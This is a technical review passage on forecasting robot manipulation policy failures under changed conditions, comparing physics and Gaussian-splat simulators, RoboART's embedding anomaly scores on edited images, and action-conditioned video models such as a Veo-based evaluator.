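Li and colleagues tried two ways of dealing with appearance. In "visual matching" they combined the overlay with real textures, projected from photographs onto the simulated objects, and recoloured the simulated arm. In "variant aggregation" they heavily randomised the scene's appearance instead of matching it to the real one, and averaged the policy's success over the variants. Visual matching did better overall at ranking six policy checkpoints on three groups of tasks, with an average MMRV of 0.056 against 0.143 and an average Pearson correlation of 0.924 against 0.778. Nearly all of the difference came from opening and closing drawers. The two methods had the same MMRV on moving one object near another.

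Partial matching could be worse than none. On the drawer tasks, with three policies, the MMRV was 0.087 with no matching, 0.050 with everything matched, and 0.142 with the backdrop and drawers matched but not the arm. Li and colleagues suspect that the policies reacted badly to images whose parts looked mismatched.

For the sensitivity test they took two versions of a policy called RT-1, one of them trained with artificially altered images. They changed the backdrop, lighting, distractors, table texture and camera pose separately, with two settings for each factor, and measured the change in success on the real robot and in simulation:

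ΔSuccess(factor) = ½ Σ_k ( Success(factor, setting k) − Success(base) )

Camera pose and table texture lowered performance the most in both the real world and simulation, while lighting and distractors had relatively little effect. The simulation also reproduced the difference between plain and patterned tables. Plain tables in new colours lowered real performance by 4% on average and simulated performance by 2%, while patterned tables lowered them by 25% and 24%.

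They also used the simulator to make a prediction before testing on the real robot. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base never succeeded with the untuned arm colours but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the matched versions, whereas another policy, RT-1-X, was less affected by the arm's appearance. The team then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's.

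This evidence is good but limited. The sensitivity test covers five factors and two closely related policies. It also used the randomised scenes, not the photographic overlay, so it does not show that the overlay would predict the effect of a new lamp. Li and colleagues collected more than 1,500 paired simulated and real attempts over two robots and eight families of tasks, but most of these support comparisons between policies. Even those comparisons may not carry over to other set-ups. Hickok cites a later study of five policies, with 1,115 real attempts, in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the real-world ranking.

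### Newer systems rank policies well

Most VLAs in use today rely on a wrist camera, which SIMPLER's overlay cannot handle. PolaRiS can render its splat from any angle, so Jain and colleagues could test such VLAs, including π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that generates movements one piece at a time instead of by diffusion. They built six scenes at two universities and ran 20 real and 50 simulated attempts per policy in each scene. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene.

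When Jain and colleagues tested the original policies in simulation, the correlations were too low to rank them accurately. To find out why, they ran π0-FAST with real images and simulated motion, and then with simulated images and real motion. Its performance did not fall in the first case, but it fell by about 25% over three tasks in the second. They suspected slight differences in lighting and missing shadows between objects. So they trained each policy once for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real data and 10% simulated data, which came from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes. The policies then needed no further training for the six test scenes.

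That is a reasonable step for comparing policies, since all of them get the same extra training. It is awkward for a red team because the training is meant to reduce the policy's sensitivity to small visual differences, which is often what the red team wants to measure. If the robot will run the original network, the red team would be testing a different and possibly more robust one in simulation.

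Ranawaka and colleagues avoid the problem by running the policies in simulation without any such training. Over seven tasks and five policies, they report a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018. When they ran PolaRiS without its extra training, its mean correlation was more than 0.59 lower. Some of the tasks involve drawers or two arms working together. The comparisons are small, with five policies tested on the four easier tasks and only three on the three harder ones.

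*RoboLab* compares its simulated success rates with ratings from RoboArena, which ranks policies by real trials. The simulated and real scenes don't correspond one to one, so this tests whether a general simulated benchmark can rank policies. The Pearson correlation was 0.68. RoboLab ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena (a Spearman correlation of 1.00), though a random ordering would match one time in 24.

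Hickok's benchmark uses the SO-101, an arm that costs about $120–150 in parts. He made a simulated copy of his own set-up and compared five policies that had never trained on real data from it: four VLAs and a language model that writes code to control the arm. He ran the same version of each policy in simulation and on the real arm. The five policies ranked in the same order in both, with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and an MMRV of 0.000.

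The 95% confidence interval for that MMRV extends to 0.169, slightly worse than prediction B in the earlier table. Some of the real results were close together. For example, the language-model agent succeeded in 29 of 45 real attempts and one of the VLAs in 24 of 45, a gap that chance could easily produce. The simulation also overestimated every policy's success rate, by between 9 and 31 percentage points. Part of that error may come from the unfamiliar real environment. Because the errors vary so widely, subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct them.

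| System | What the comparison ranks | Agreement with the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, by Li and colleagues | 6 policy checkpoints on 3 groups of tasks | Pearson 0.924, MMRV 0.056 |
| PolaRiS, by Jain and colleagues | VLAs in 6 scenes, after extra training | Pearson 0.9 |
| SimFoundry, by Ranawaka and colleagues | 3 or 5 policies on each of 7 tasks | Pearson 0.911, MMRV 0.018 |
| *RoboLab* | 4 policies, against real-world ratings | Spearman 1.00, Pearson 0.68 |
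| SO-101 Bench, by Hickok | 5 policies | Spearman 1.00, MMRV 0.000 |

### Ranking conditions for one policy

Every row of that table compares policies, but a red team has one policy and wants to compare conditions. A simulator that rendered every scene in the same light might still rank policies perfectly, because a policy that grasps poorly would do so in any light. But it would predict that changing the lighting never hurts performance.

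SIMPLER's test of five factors is the most direct evidence that simulation can rank conditions. Hickok adds a comparison across 15 combinations of task and object group (objects seen in training, new examples of familiar kinds, and entirely new kinds). The simulated and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, so the combinations that were hard in simulation were mostly hard in reality. But the two sets of results came from separate networks, one trained only on simulated demonstrations and the other only on real ones. This suggests that simulation captures which tasks and objects are difficult in general, but it doesn't show that simulation can predict where a given network will fail. The comparison also didn't cover lighting or camera pose. *RoboLab*'s finding about the wrist camera does concern conditions, but it comes from simulation alone.

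A proper test would apply the same list of changes to the same policy in both places. *RoboSnap* (2026) describes a workable list for the real side, made one change at a time with the instruction and target object held fixed:

- shift the object by about 10 cm
- add cubes and fruit to the table
- switch off the room light
- cover the table with a cloth
- move the camera
- start the arm from another pose

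Six conditions are few for a rank correlation, but two or three settings of each would give a useful comparison.

Suppose the copy does respond to changes much as the real scene does but is too optimistic throughout, as Hickok's was. The red team can then use the simulated loss instead of the simulated score. Write S_nom and S_f for simulated success under nominal conditions and with factor f changed, and R_nom for the real nominal rate, which the team already has. Two simple forecasts of the real rate are

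same loss: R_nom − (S_nom − S_f)

same proportion: R_nom × S_f / S_nom

If a policy succeeds in 65% of hardware trials under the original light, and its simulated success rate drops from 85% to 50% under blue light, subtracting the 35-point drop from the hardware rate gives a forecast of 30%, and multiplying the hardware rate by 50/85 gives 38%. The uncorrected simulated rate would give 50%. Both corrections assume that the simulator overestimates success by the same amount or factor under both lights, which is worth checking with a few hardware trials in at least one changed condition.

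### The light in the photographs

Lighting is the factor that a scanned scene handles worst. The colour of a matt surface in a photograph is roughly

c = ρ × E

where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects and E is the light falling on it. A splat stores c. To show the surface under a new lamp, the renderer would need ρ, and the photographs do not separate the two.

Suppose a cardboard box with reflectance ρ = 0.6 is filmed while half of its lid is in shadow. If the illumination E is 1 in the light and 0.5 in the shadow, the splat records 0.6 on one half and 0.3 on the other. When the team then simulates even light, both halves should come out at 0.6, but the shadow remains because the splat stored it as part of the cardboard's color. Bare steel is harder still, because the scan also records reflections of the window.

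A splat can reproduce some lighting changes better than others. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) lists ambient brightness, directional light and shadow among the things to vary. A splat can approximate a dimmer or bluer room by multiplying every colour by one factor. Low sun through a window changes the direction of the light and casts new shadows, which this scaling can't imitate. Even the dimmer room needs a realistic camera model, because the cameras in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* compensated for most of the missing light.

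Current systems mostly work around the problem. *Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models the movable objects as ordinary meshes, which a renderer can relight, and can place them in front of a splat of the surroundings. The system varies lighting, among other things, when it generates new scenes for training. But if a new lamp changes the light on the tins while the wall behind them keeps the lighting it was filmed in, the parts of the image no longer match. SIMPLER's drawer tests suggest that a policy may react to the mismatch itself.

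Using meshes for everything would avoid that, but the scenes would be somewhat less realistic. When Jain and colleagues rendered their scenes conventionally, the scores agreed less well with the real robot than those from the splats did. The captured light also remained, because they had copied the splat's colours onto the meshes. *RobotArena ∞* changes colour but not lighting, by swapping the red and blue channels of the background at four strengths. This is a reasonable test of how a policy handles an oddly coloured wall, but it gives little evidence of how the policy would handle light from a lamp.

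For a known site, a simpler solution is to film it again under different lighting. Capturing a scene for PolaRiS takes 5 to 10 minutes, so the team could scan the packing station at noon and again when the sun is low, then build a simulated copy from each scan. Each copy would contain the real shadows and reflections from that time of day. Someone would also have to photograph the loose objects in both lights. This method doesn't help with lighting that nobody can arrange at the site, but it doesn't require running a robot there.

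### Mass, friction and contact

The strongest case for a physics simulator is a change such as the heavier tins at the packing station, which no edited photograph can represent. A gripper with two fingers, each pressing with force N, can hold a tin of mass m still only if

2 μ N ≥ m g

where μ is the friction coefficient between finger and tin, and g is 9.8 m/s². With N = 10 newtons and μ = 0.4, the limit is about 820 g. A simulator applies this kind of rule at every step, together with the extra force needed to accelerate the tin, so it can show a tin slipping halfway to the box.

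The prediction is only as accurate as the physical values in the simulator. If μ is actually 0.3, the limit falls to about 610 g, and a 700 g tin that holds in simulation will drop in reality. Yet most of these systems guess these values. Jain and colleagues use the simulator's default contact settings and let the user estimate masses. Ranawaka and colleagues ask a vision-language model for mass and friction. Li and colleagues look up typical densities for each material. When Gu and colleagues have recordings of real interactions, they adjust the physical values until the simulated motion matches the recorded motion.

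Guessed physical values may be adequate for ranking policies. Li and colleagues varied the mass of a can, the friction of the gripper and the friction in the cabinet's joints within plausible limits, and the simulated rankings still agreed closely with the real ones. But success rates moved by as much as 15%, and an error of that size could hide the effect of a heavier tin or produce a false one. At a known site the important values are easy to measure. The team can weigh the tins, and it can estimate friction by laying a tin on a board covered with the gripper's pad material and tilting the board until the tin slides. The coefficient of friction, μ, is the tangent of the angle at which the tin starts to slide.

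Jain and colleagues say that deformable objects and complex contact remain difficult for current simulators, and every object in Hickok's benchmark is rigid, though Gu and colleagues do simulate cloth, rope and soft bodies. At the packing station, a forecast for tins would deserve more trust than one for plastic bags or strips of tape. A simulator that predicts success well may still predict collisions poorly, as *MANIGUARD*'s low correlation for safety violations showed.

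### What a scene costs

Building a new PolaRiS scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total, including fitting the splat. Ranawaka and colleagues report about five minutes of automatic processing per object. Another three minutes of manual adjustment per object raised their geometric accuracy score from 0.81–0.92 to 0.93–0.99. Objects with moving parts can take longer, and modeling cabinets by hand was the most laborious part of building SIMPLER.

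Modeling the objects more carefully may be worth the effort. Hickok tuned the appearance and physical properties of about 60 reconstructed objects to match the real ones. He also cites a comparison in which carefully authored scenes had a correlation of 0.90 with the real robot, versus 0.51 for a default reconstruction.

Once the copy exists, running attempts takes little time or supervision. Testing each of the 24 single changes in the earlier example 50 times requires 1,200 attempts. At the minute per trial that Liao and colleagues needed, this would take 20 hours on the robot, plus time to rearrange the room between conditions. SIMPLER's simulated scenes ran about seven times faster than real time on one consumer graphics card, with nobody present.

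## Predicting failure from edited images

The team at the packing station could also test the policy without moving the arm, in reality or in simulation, by editing photographs it already has to show other conditions. If the policy's network responds very differently to the edited images than to normal ones, the policy may well fail in those conditions.

Majumdar and colleagues developed this idea into a method called RoboART (robotics automated red teaming), partly because an accurate simulator for a camera-guided policy can take months to set up. PolaRiS has since cut that to about an hour, so avoiding a simulator now saves less time. But Majumdar and colleagues also ran a hardware test comparing many conditions for the same policy, which most of the simulators described above lack.

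### From a photograph to a success rate

A red team receives nominal observations, and RoboART uses only those from the very start of each attempt. Those from the training data form the reference set, S_nom, and the held-out ones form the validation set, S_val.

For each condition, Majumdar and colleagues first edited images from held-out attempts using Imagen 3, an image generator that follows written instructions. For the trash can, the instruction was to add a large black one at the edge of the pink mat without hiding any objects or changing anything else. Imagen made four versions of each image. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, then compared them with the original and picked the best one that followed the instruction. If none did, the software discarded that image. Gemini received only a shortened instruction because the full text made it reject many acceptable edits.

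The edited images then go into the policy's network, which partway through condenses its inputs into a long list of numbers called an embedding, φ(o). In these diffusion policies, the embedding guides the removal of noise. If the network has learned to ignore the wall behind the table, a new wall colour will barely change the embedding, even if it looks striking to a person. Distance between embeddings is therefore a better guide to the policy's behaviour than distance between pixels.

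RoboART measures the cosine distance between two embeddings:

d(o, o′) = 1 − φ(o) · φ(o′) / ( ‖φ(o)‖ ‖φ(o′)‖ )

It is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The anomaly score of an image is its average distance to the k most similar images in the reference set:

s(o) = (1/k) Σ d(o, o_j), summed over the k nearest images o_j in S_nom

With k = 5 and nearest distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, the score is 0.04.

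The method also needs a threshold τ above which an image counts as an anomaly. It scores the n validation images, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position

m = ⌈ (n + 1) × R_nom ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The anomaly rate α_f is the share of edited images for condition f that score above τ, and the forecast is

predicted R_f = 1 − α_f

For example, with 99 validation images and a nominal success rate of 0.65, m is 100 × 0.65 = 65, so the threshold is the 65th smallest score. If 80 of 100 blue-lit images score above it, the anomaly rate is 0.80 and the predicted success rate under blue light is 0.20.

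### What the threshold guarantees

This way of choosing τ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique for setting thresholds with a known error rate. If a new nominal image comes from the same source as the 99 validation images, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 65% chance of being among the lowest 65, and at most a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds regardless of how the network works.

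RoboART uses a high false-alarm rate, 35%, so that its predicted success rate under nominal conditions, one minus the anomaly rate, matches the 65% that the team measured on the robot. This match is built in, so it is not evidence that the method works.

The guarantee is also an average over all the validation sets the team might have collected. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a formula for how much the false-alarm rate can vary from one set to another. In the example, the share of nominal images below the threshold follows a Beta distribution with parameters 65 and 35, so the actual false-alarm rate will usually lie between about 26% and 45%. The tutorial suggests about 1,000 validation images for most purposes, which would narrow the range to roughly 32–38%. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized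 Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) derives the same distribution for an outlier detector in robot control and recommends using it to decide how much data to collect.

The nominal success rate is uncertain too. Majumdar and colleagues measured 65% in 30 trials per policy, which is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 80%. An error in this rate moves the threshold and shifts the forecasts for all conditions in the same direction. The ranking may stay the same, but the predicted success rates will be wrong.

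A correct overall rate can hide differences between kinds of image. In the tutorial's example, two groups make up 90% and 10% of a population. A method that is always right about the first group and always wrong about the second still meets a 90% guarantee. Similarly, nearly all the false alarms on a robot's nominal images might come from images of cans rather than soft toys.

The guarantee applies only to nominal images. It does not limit how many harmless blue-lit images the detector will flag, and it does not establish that the robot will fail when an image is flagged.

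### Why an anomaly need not be a failure

The real success rate can be written exactly as

R_f = (1 − α_f) + P(flagged but succeeds) − P(not flagged but fails)

RoboART's forecast is only the first term. It is correct when flagged attempts that succeed are exactly as common as unflagged attempts that fail. The threshold makes these two kinds of mistake roughly cancel under nominal conditions, but they may not cancel under blue light.

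At the packing station, a new trash can might push 60 of 100 images over the anomaly threshold but cause only 20 failures. The forecast success rate would be 40%, while the real rate would be 80%. Heavier tins would cause the opposite error. They wouldn't change how the starting images look, so the anomaly rate would stay near 35% and the forecast near 65%, even if the gripper dropped every tin.

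A detector that flags unusual conditions can easily raise false alarms or miss failures, as the test data in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) suggest. In a simulated sorting task, the policy succeeded in 57% of attempts outside its training conditions, so a detector that flagged all of them as failures would be wrong more often than right. In a stacking task, the policy failed in 40% of attempts within its training conditions, where the detector would have nothing unusual to flag.

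An embedding can also register changes that are too small to matter. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a policy trained on demonstrations with three slightly different combinations of table and bowl colour. The policy worked with table colours close to those and failed with very different ones. Its internal features still contained the colour information, and a detector using those features flagged the slight differences within the training data.

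Runtime monitors have had similar problems. *Rewind-IL* (2026) tested several detectors that measure embedding distance, with thresholds that should have allowed almost no false alarms. On some tasks, such detectors flagged every successful attempt because the embeddings drifted naturally as the robot worked. RoboART is less prone to this problem because it uses only the first image. Still, cosine distance may not be the best score. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) found in simulated tasks that detectors with a learned score generally outperformed those that, like RoboART, compute a score from the finished policy without further training.

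Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, used nearly the same procedure for programs that sort images or text into categories. They chose a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples below it equalled the known error rate, then used the share of new examples below it as the predicted error rate. Their predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also proved that no method can work for every kind of change without assumptions about the change, because the same inputs can have different correct answers, as happens for the robot with the heavy tins.

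A team can check whether the anomaly score is related to failure on its own robot without running new trials, by scoring the first image from each nominal trial it used to measure R_nom. If the failed attempts tend to have higher scores than the successful ones, the score is picking up something relevant. Otherwise, the threshold reproduces the 35% failure rate without identifying which attempts fail, which would be a reason to distrust forecasts for other conditions too. Even a positive result would not prove that the score works under blue light.

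### The test on hardware

Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART on their two grasping policies. The simpler one, a standard diffusion policy, always generates the arm's path itself. The other is a hybrid, which chooses between generating the path and naming a single point for a motion planner to reach. The twelve conditions were:

- red, green or blue light
- a red, green or blue table covering
- a black trash can, a white trash can, a laptop or a candle
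- a person close to the table
- a different table height

For each condition, the researchers edited 100 images to make the forecast and ran each policy at least 20 times on the robot, for more than 500 trials in all. In a separate test, they ran the detector on real images taken at the start of those trials instead of edited ones, using about 20 per condition.

| | Hybrid policy | Standard diffusion policy |
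|---|---|---|
| Edited images: Spearman correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Edited images: mean absolute error | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Real images: Spearman correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Real images: mean absolute error | 0.20 | 0.21 |

RoboART correctly predicted the broad pattern for the hybrid policy. Distractors, including the person, did little harm, coloured light and coloured table coverings did moderate harm, and the change in table height did the most. RoboART also correctly predicted that the standard policy would be more vulnerable than the hybrid to blue light and the new table height.

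A correlation of 0.8 over twelve conditions is unlikely to be luck, but it could arise even if similar conditions were ranked at random. Suppose the real results fall into three groups, with the five distractors at the top, the six colour changes in the middle and the table height at the bottom. A forecaster who got the groups right but ordered the conditions randomly within each group would average a Spearman correlation of 0.81. The result is therefore good evidence that RoboART can distinguish a harmful kind of change from a harmless one, which the engineer in the opening example could not do, but much weaker evidence that it can predict whether red or green light is worse.

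The choice of settings makes the results look somewhat better than they typically would. The forecasts depend on the number of neighbours, k, and the size of the reference set. Majumdar and colleagues used k = 5 with 3,000 reference images for the hybrid, which gave the lowest error of the 15 combinations they tried, and k = 10 with 500 for the standard policy. Across all the combinations, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid, with a median of 0.69, and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the standard policy, with a median of about 0.6. A team that has run no hardware trials in the changed conditions can't know which settings will work best, so it should expect correlations nearer the medians.

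### How much of the error is noise

Majumdar and colleagues remark that an average error below 0.19 is roughly within the noise of a success rate measured in about 20 trials. This is easy to check. Even a perfect forecast would differ from the measured rate, because 20 trials give only an estimate of the true rate. For a true rate R and N trials, the mean absolute difference is approximately

√(2/π) × √( R(1 − R) / N )

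With N = 20, it is about 0.09 when R = 0.5 and about 0.05 when R = 0.1. The forecast also has sampling error because it comes from 100 images, and including that raises the first figure to about 0.10.

The remark therefore holds for the hybrid policy, whose average error was 0.10, but not for the standard one, whose average error was 0.19. Even a perfect forecaster would rarely average more than about 0.14 over twelve conditions, because chance errors shrink when averaged. In a single condition, a miss of 0.19 would be within the 95% margin, which is about ±0.22 for 20 trials at 50% success. After removing the noise, an error of roughly 0.16 is due to the method, so a forecast of 50% success for the standard policy could easily mean a real rate of 35% or 65%.

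The test on real images isolates the detector because it involves no editing mistakes. For the hybrid policy, its error was nonetheless higher than the full method's, at 0.20 instead of 0.10. Majumdar and colleagues point out that this test used only a fifth as many images. That accounts for part of the difference, but with 20 images and 20 trials per condition, a perfect detector would have an average error of only about 0.13. The detector seems to make substantial errors of its own, and errors in the edited images may have happened to offset some of them in the main test.

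For the standard policy, the real-image test also needed a correction. The original threshold flagged most of the images from the changed conditions, so Majumdar and colleagues recalculated it as if the nominal success rate were 0.8 instead of 0.65. With 70 validation images, that moves the threshold from the 47th smallest score to the 57th. They suspect that 70 images were too few for this policy's embedding, which has about 264,000 numbers compared with the hybrid's 512. The correction is reasonable in a research paper, but a red team could not make it with any confidence, because it would have no hardware results to show whether the detector was flagging too many images or the policy really was that fragile.

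### What an edited first image leaves out

The edits are convincing for some conditions and crude for others. In the blue-light edit, Imagen 3 is told to tint the scene an intense blue and adjust the shadows to match. It adds the tint but does not change the shadows as a real lamp would. Low sun at the packing station would be even harder to imitate. An edit should also match the camera's output rather than the room's appearance, since the two can differ as much as they did in the dimmed-room experiment.

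The table-height edit is a rougher approximation. It enlarges the part of the image that contains the table, as if the table had moved closer to the overhead camera. The published instruction for this edit also changes the mat's colour. Since changing colour alone moderately harmed the hybrid policy, some of the predicted loss may have come from the colour rather than the height.

The generator edits the images from the robot's two cameras separately, so the trash can has one shape in the overhead view and another in the wrist view. The network may react to this mismatch, much as the policies in SIMPLER's drawer tests seemed to react to partly matched images. The forecast would then be too pessimistic, because no real scene could produce such a mismatch. Majumdar and colleagues suggest editing a three-dimensional model of the scene, such as a Gaussian splat, so that both views come from the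 same object. This would also allow edits for depth cameras, which the present method doesn't handle.

Discarding failed edits may also introduce a bias. If the generator often fails to add a laptop to a crowded table, the images that pass the check will show emptier tables than the robot will encounter. Comparing the originals whose edits were discarded with those whose edits were accepted would show whether this is happening.

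RoboART also examines only the first moment of an attempt, when the arm is in its usual starting position and any problem with the grasp has yet to occur. Zhao and colleagues' pen-holder policy failed at new table heights because it relied on the reading of the arm's height. That reading may be normal at the start of an attempt, so a first-image detector would have to detect the new table height from the images. It might still predict correctly, but for a reason that has little to do with why the policy fails.

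Majumdar and colleagues propose editing images from several moments in each attempt. That would help with a distractor that comes into the wrist camera's view only when the gripper is close. But the recorded images follow the path the arm took under nominal conditions. If blue light makes the arm drift to the left, no recorded image shows what the cameras would see from there. One way to let the policy's actions determine the later images is to generate video from an edited first image, as *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* does.

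For changes that the cameras don't show, such as the heavier tins, Majumdar and colleagues themselves recommend physics simulation.

### Collecting data where the forecast is worst

A forecast can be useful for choosing training data even if the success rates it predicts are somewhat off. Majumdar and colleagues took the three conditions with the lowest predicted success for the hybrid policy: blue light, the blue table covering and the new table height. They recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each, or roughly 100 attempts. Then they continued training the policy on 80% old data and 20% new data, and ran it on the robot again.

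Success in the three conditions rose to between 2 and 7 times its earlier level, and success under nominal conditions also improved. Success rose to between 2 and 5 times its earlier level in the red and green versions of the lighting and table covering, for which there was no new data.

These multiples make the gains look larger than they are, because the starting success rates were low. Success can rise sevenfold only if it starts at 14% or less. Still, the gains are large for three hours of recording.

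The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the right conditions, because Majumdar and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on three hours of data from other conditions, or on three more hours of nominal data. The improvement under nominal conditions suggests that extra training helped in general. If blue data improved performance under red and green light, red data might have improved performance under blue light. The exact ranking of the colours may not have mattered much, as long as the new data included some unusual colours.

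### Later tests of policy embeddings

Zha, Badithela, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) supply some of the missing comparisons in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, which presents a method for deciding which environmental factors deserve new demonstrations. The method trains several policies with increasing amounts of data on one pair of factors, such as lighting and table texture, and measures each policy's success in the target environment. A curve fitted to those results estimates how much success would improve with more data on that pair. The new demonstrations then go to the pair with the steepest predicted gain.

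Measuring success for so many policies takes a lot of work, so Zha and colleagues also tried a version that uses embedding similarity instead. For each starting image from the target environment, they find the most similar training image in the policy's embedding space, then average the similarities. This is close to RoboART's anomaly score with k = 1, except that it has no threshold and uses unedited images of the target environment. Someone has to set up the new scenes and photograph them, but the robot doesn't have to attempt the task.

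The table gives percentage success rates in simulation after adding 20 or 100 demonstrations. "Weakest factor" means giving all the new data to the factor with the lowest measured success. Majumdar and colleagues did something similar with their predictions.

| Task and number of new demonstrations | Equal split | Weakest factor | Curves from success | Curves from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
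| Pick and place, 20 | 56.1 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 70.9 |
| Peg insertion, 20 | 43.8 | 42.0 | 45.5 | 45.2 |
| Pulling a cube with a tool, 20 | 57.7 | 73.3 | 76.3 | 73.5 |
| Pick and place, 100 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 64.4 | 74.1 |
| Peg insertion, 100 | 49.5 | 52.7 | 57.9 | 53.3 |
| Pulling a cube with a tool, 100 | 78.5 | 62.5 | 83.4 | 73.4 |

On average over these six cases, the curves from embeddings did as well as the curves from measured success (65.1% and 64.9%). Choosing the weakest factor did barely better than an equal split (59.2% and 58.3%), even though it used measured success rather than a forecast. Evidently, more data doesn't always help most in the condition where a policy does worst. A team that uses RoboART to plan its data collection should probably spread new demonstrations over several of the conditions with poor forecasts, as Majumdar and colleagues did, instead of collecting them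 all in the condition with the lowest forecast.

The embedding results are less consistent than the averages suggest. An equal split did better in the last row, although Zha and colleagues write that the embedding version consistently beat the simpler strategies. On the cube task with 20 new demonstrations, changing k from 1 to 5 lowered the final success rate from 73.5% to 41.7%, yet they describe the embedding version as insensitive to k.

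Zha and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot with π0, so there is some evidence for VLAs. A VLA has many internal layers, and it isn't obvious which to use as the embedding. They used attention weights, which record how strongly the movement-generating part of the network draws on each part of the image and instruction. On two of three tasks, these weights correctly identified the pair of factors where new data would help most. On the third, they ranked the only two pairs in the wrong order. Another candidate, the partly formed action after the first denoising step, could identify only the least useful pair, also on two of the three tasks.

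These experiments support using embeddings to decide where to collect data. They don't test whether embeddings can predict a success rate, because Zha and colleagues rescale the similarities first, and the rescaled values no longer correspond to specific success rates.

Recent work suggests ways to improve on a single distance. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) separate a policy's internal activity into individual features and link them to factors such as the arm's position and its surroundings. They use both successful and failed attempts to learn how these features behave before a failure, so their detector has some information about which unusual responses matter. The detector works while the robot is running, but the same features could in principle help a red team see why an edited image produces abnormal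 activity in the policy.

The policy's actions could also help predict failure. *RACE* (2026) ranks different versions of a policy without new trials by comparing their predicted actions with recorded successful attempts. It also accounts for the fact that small, persistent deviations may be harmless while one wrong turn breaks a cup. A red team could adapt the idea to edited images. Turning the light blue doesn't change where the gripper should go, so the team can give the policy the original and the blue image, with the same random starting noise, and compare the two movements. If they are nearly identical, a high anomaly score is probably a false alarm, at least for the first second of motion. The comparison would not work for a new table height, because the correct movement changes too.

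## Predicting failure by generating video of the robot

Comparing the policy's movements on an original and an edited image covers only the first second of an attempt. To follow the rest, the team at the packing station needs to know what the cameras would show after that second, how the policy would respond, and so on to the end. Given the current camera images and the movements the policy has chosen, an action-conditioned video model generates the frames that should follow.

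An ordinary video generator works from a written description. If asked to show a robot arm putting a tin in a box, it would probably show the arm succeeding. An action-conditioned model receives the arm's commanded positions, so if the policy steers the gripper 3 cm to the left of the tin, the video should show the fingers closing and missing it.

### One attempt, step by step

Google DeepMind published the most relevant test of this method, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, in December 2025. Its robot has two arms and four cameras: one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist. In one test, the policy had to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush with a banana also on the table. The steps were:

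1. An image editor adds the brush to a photograph from the overhead camera, and the instruction becomes "put pink brush in bowl with handover".
2. A version of Veo 2, a general-purpose video generator, fills in the other three camera views from the edited one.
3. The policy receives the images and the instruction and returns an action chunk, which is one second of movement at 50 commands per second.
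4. Another version of Veo 2, fine-tuned on robot recordings, takes the images and the arm positions that the policy has commanded, and generates the next frames for all four cameras.
5. The newest frames go back to the policy, which chooses its next chunk, and the cycle repeats until the video is eight seconds long.
6. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

Step 2 addresses a weakness of RoboART, which edits each camera's image separately and so may show the same trash can with different shapes in different views. In step 4, the model handles the four views as tiles of a single picture, which helps keep them consistent as the arms move.

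In symbols, let ô₀ be the edited images, ℓ the instruction, π the policy and M the video model. One round is

(a₁, …, a_H) = π(ô₀, ℓ)

(ô₁, …, ô_H) ~ M( · | ô₀, a₁, …, a_H)

and the next round starts from ô_H. The sign ~ means that M draws one possible future at random, so two videos with the same start can end differently. The predicted success rate for a condition is the share of its videos that end in success.

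Many policies also take the arm's position as input, which a video doesn't contain. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculates it by adding up the policy's joint-velocity commands, so the reading always agrees with the commands. On a real robot, the bench could stop the arm, and the reading would stop changing too.

The policy receives the instruction, but withholding it from the video model is safer. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, found that text made their model follow the actions less well, because the video could show what the words described instead of what the commands would do. They gave the model the same general sentence for every robot video. Jeon and colleagues give their video model no text.

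### What the Veo study measured

The team first checked the method under nominal conditions, using five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with varied objects and backdrops. Some instructions were reworded, misspelled, written in another language, or made more or less specific. The team ran eight checkpoints (saved versions) of a Gemini Robotics VLA in generated video and on the robot. The success rates predicted from the video ranked the checkpoints accurately but were lower than the real ones.

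They then made four kinds of change to the scenes:

- a red, green or blue cloth as a new background
- a small soft toy as a distractor
- a large soft toy as a distractor
- an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle

The team physically recreated each edited scene as closely as they could and ran five of the checkpoints there. In all, the study used more than 1,600 hardware trials.

For a red team, the most important comparison is for Policy A, the checkpoint with the best nominal performance. The videos predicted that soft toys of both sizes would reduce its performance least, cloths more, and unfamiliar objects most. The hardware trials produced broadly the same order, and the MMRV of 0.06 and Pearson correlation of 0.86 given earlier reflect this agreement.

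The agreement was imperfect. An MMRV of 0.06 could come from a single pair ranked in the wrong order, with real success rates that differed by about 12 percentage points. The two toy sizes are the most likely pair, since the study treats them as similar.

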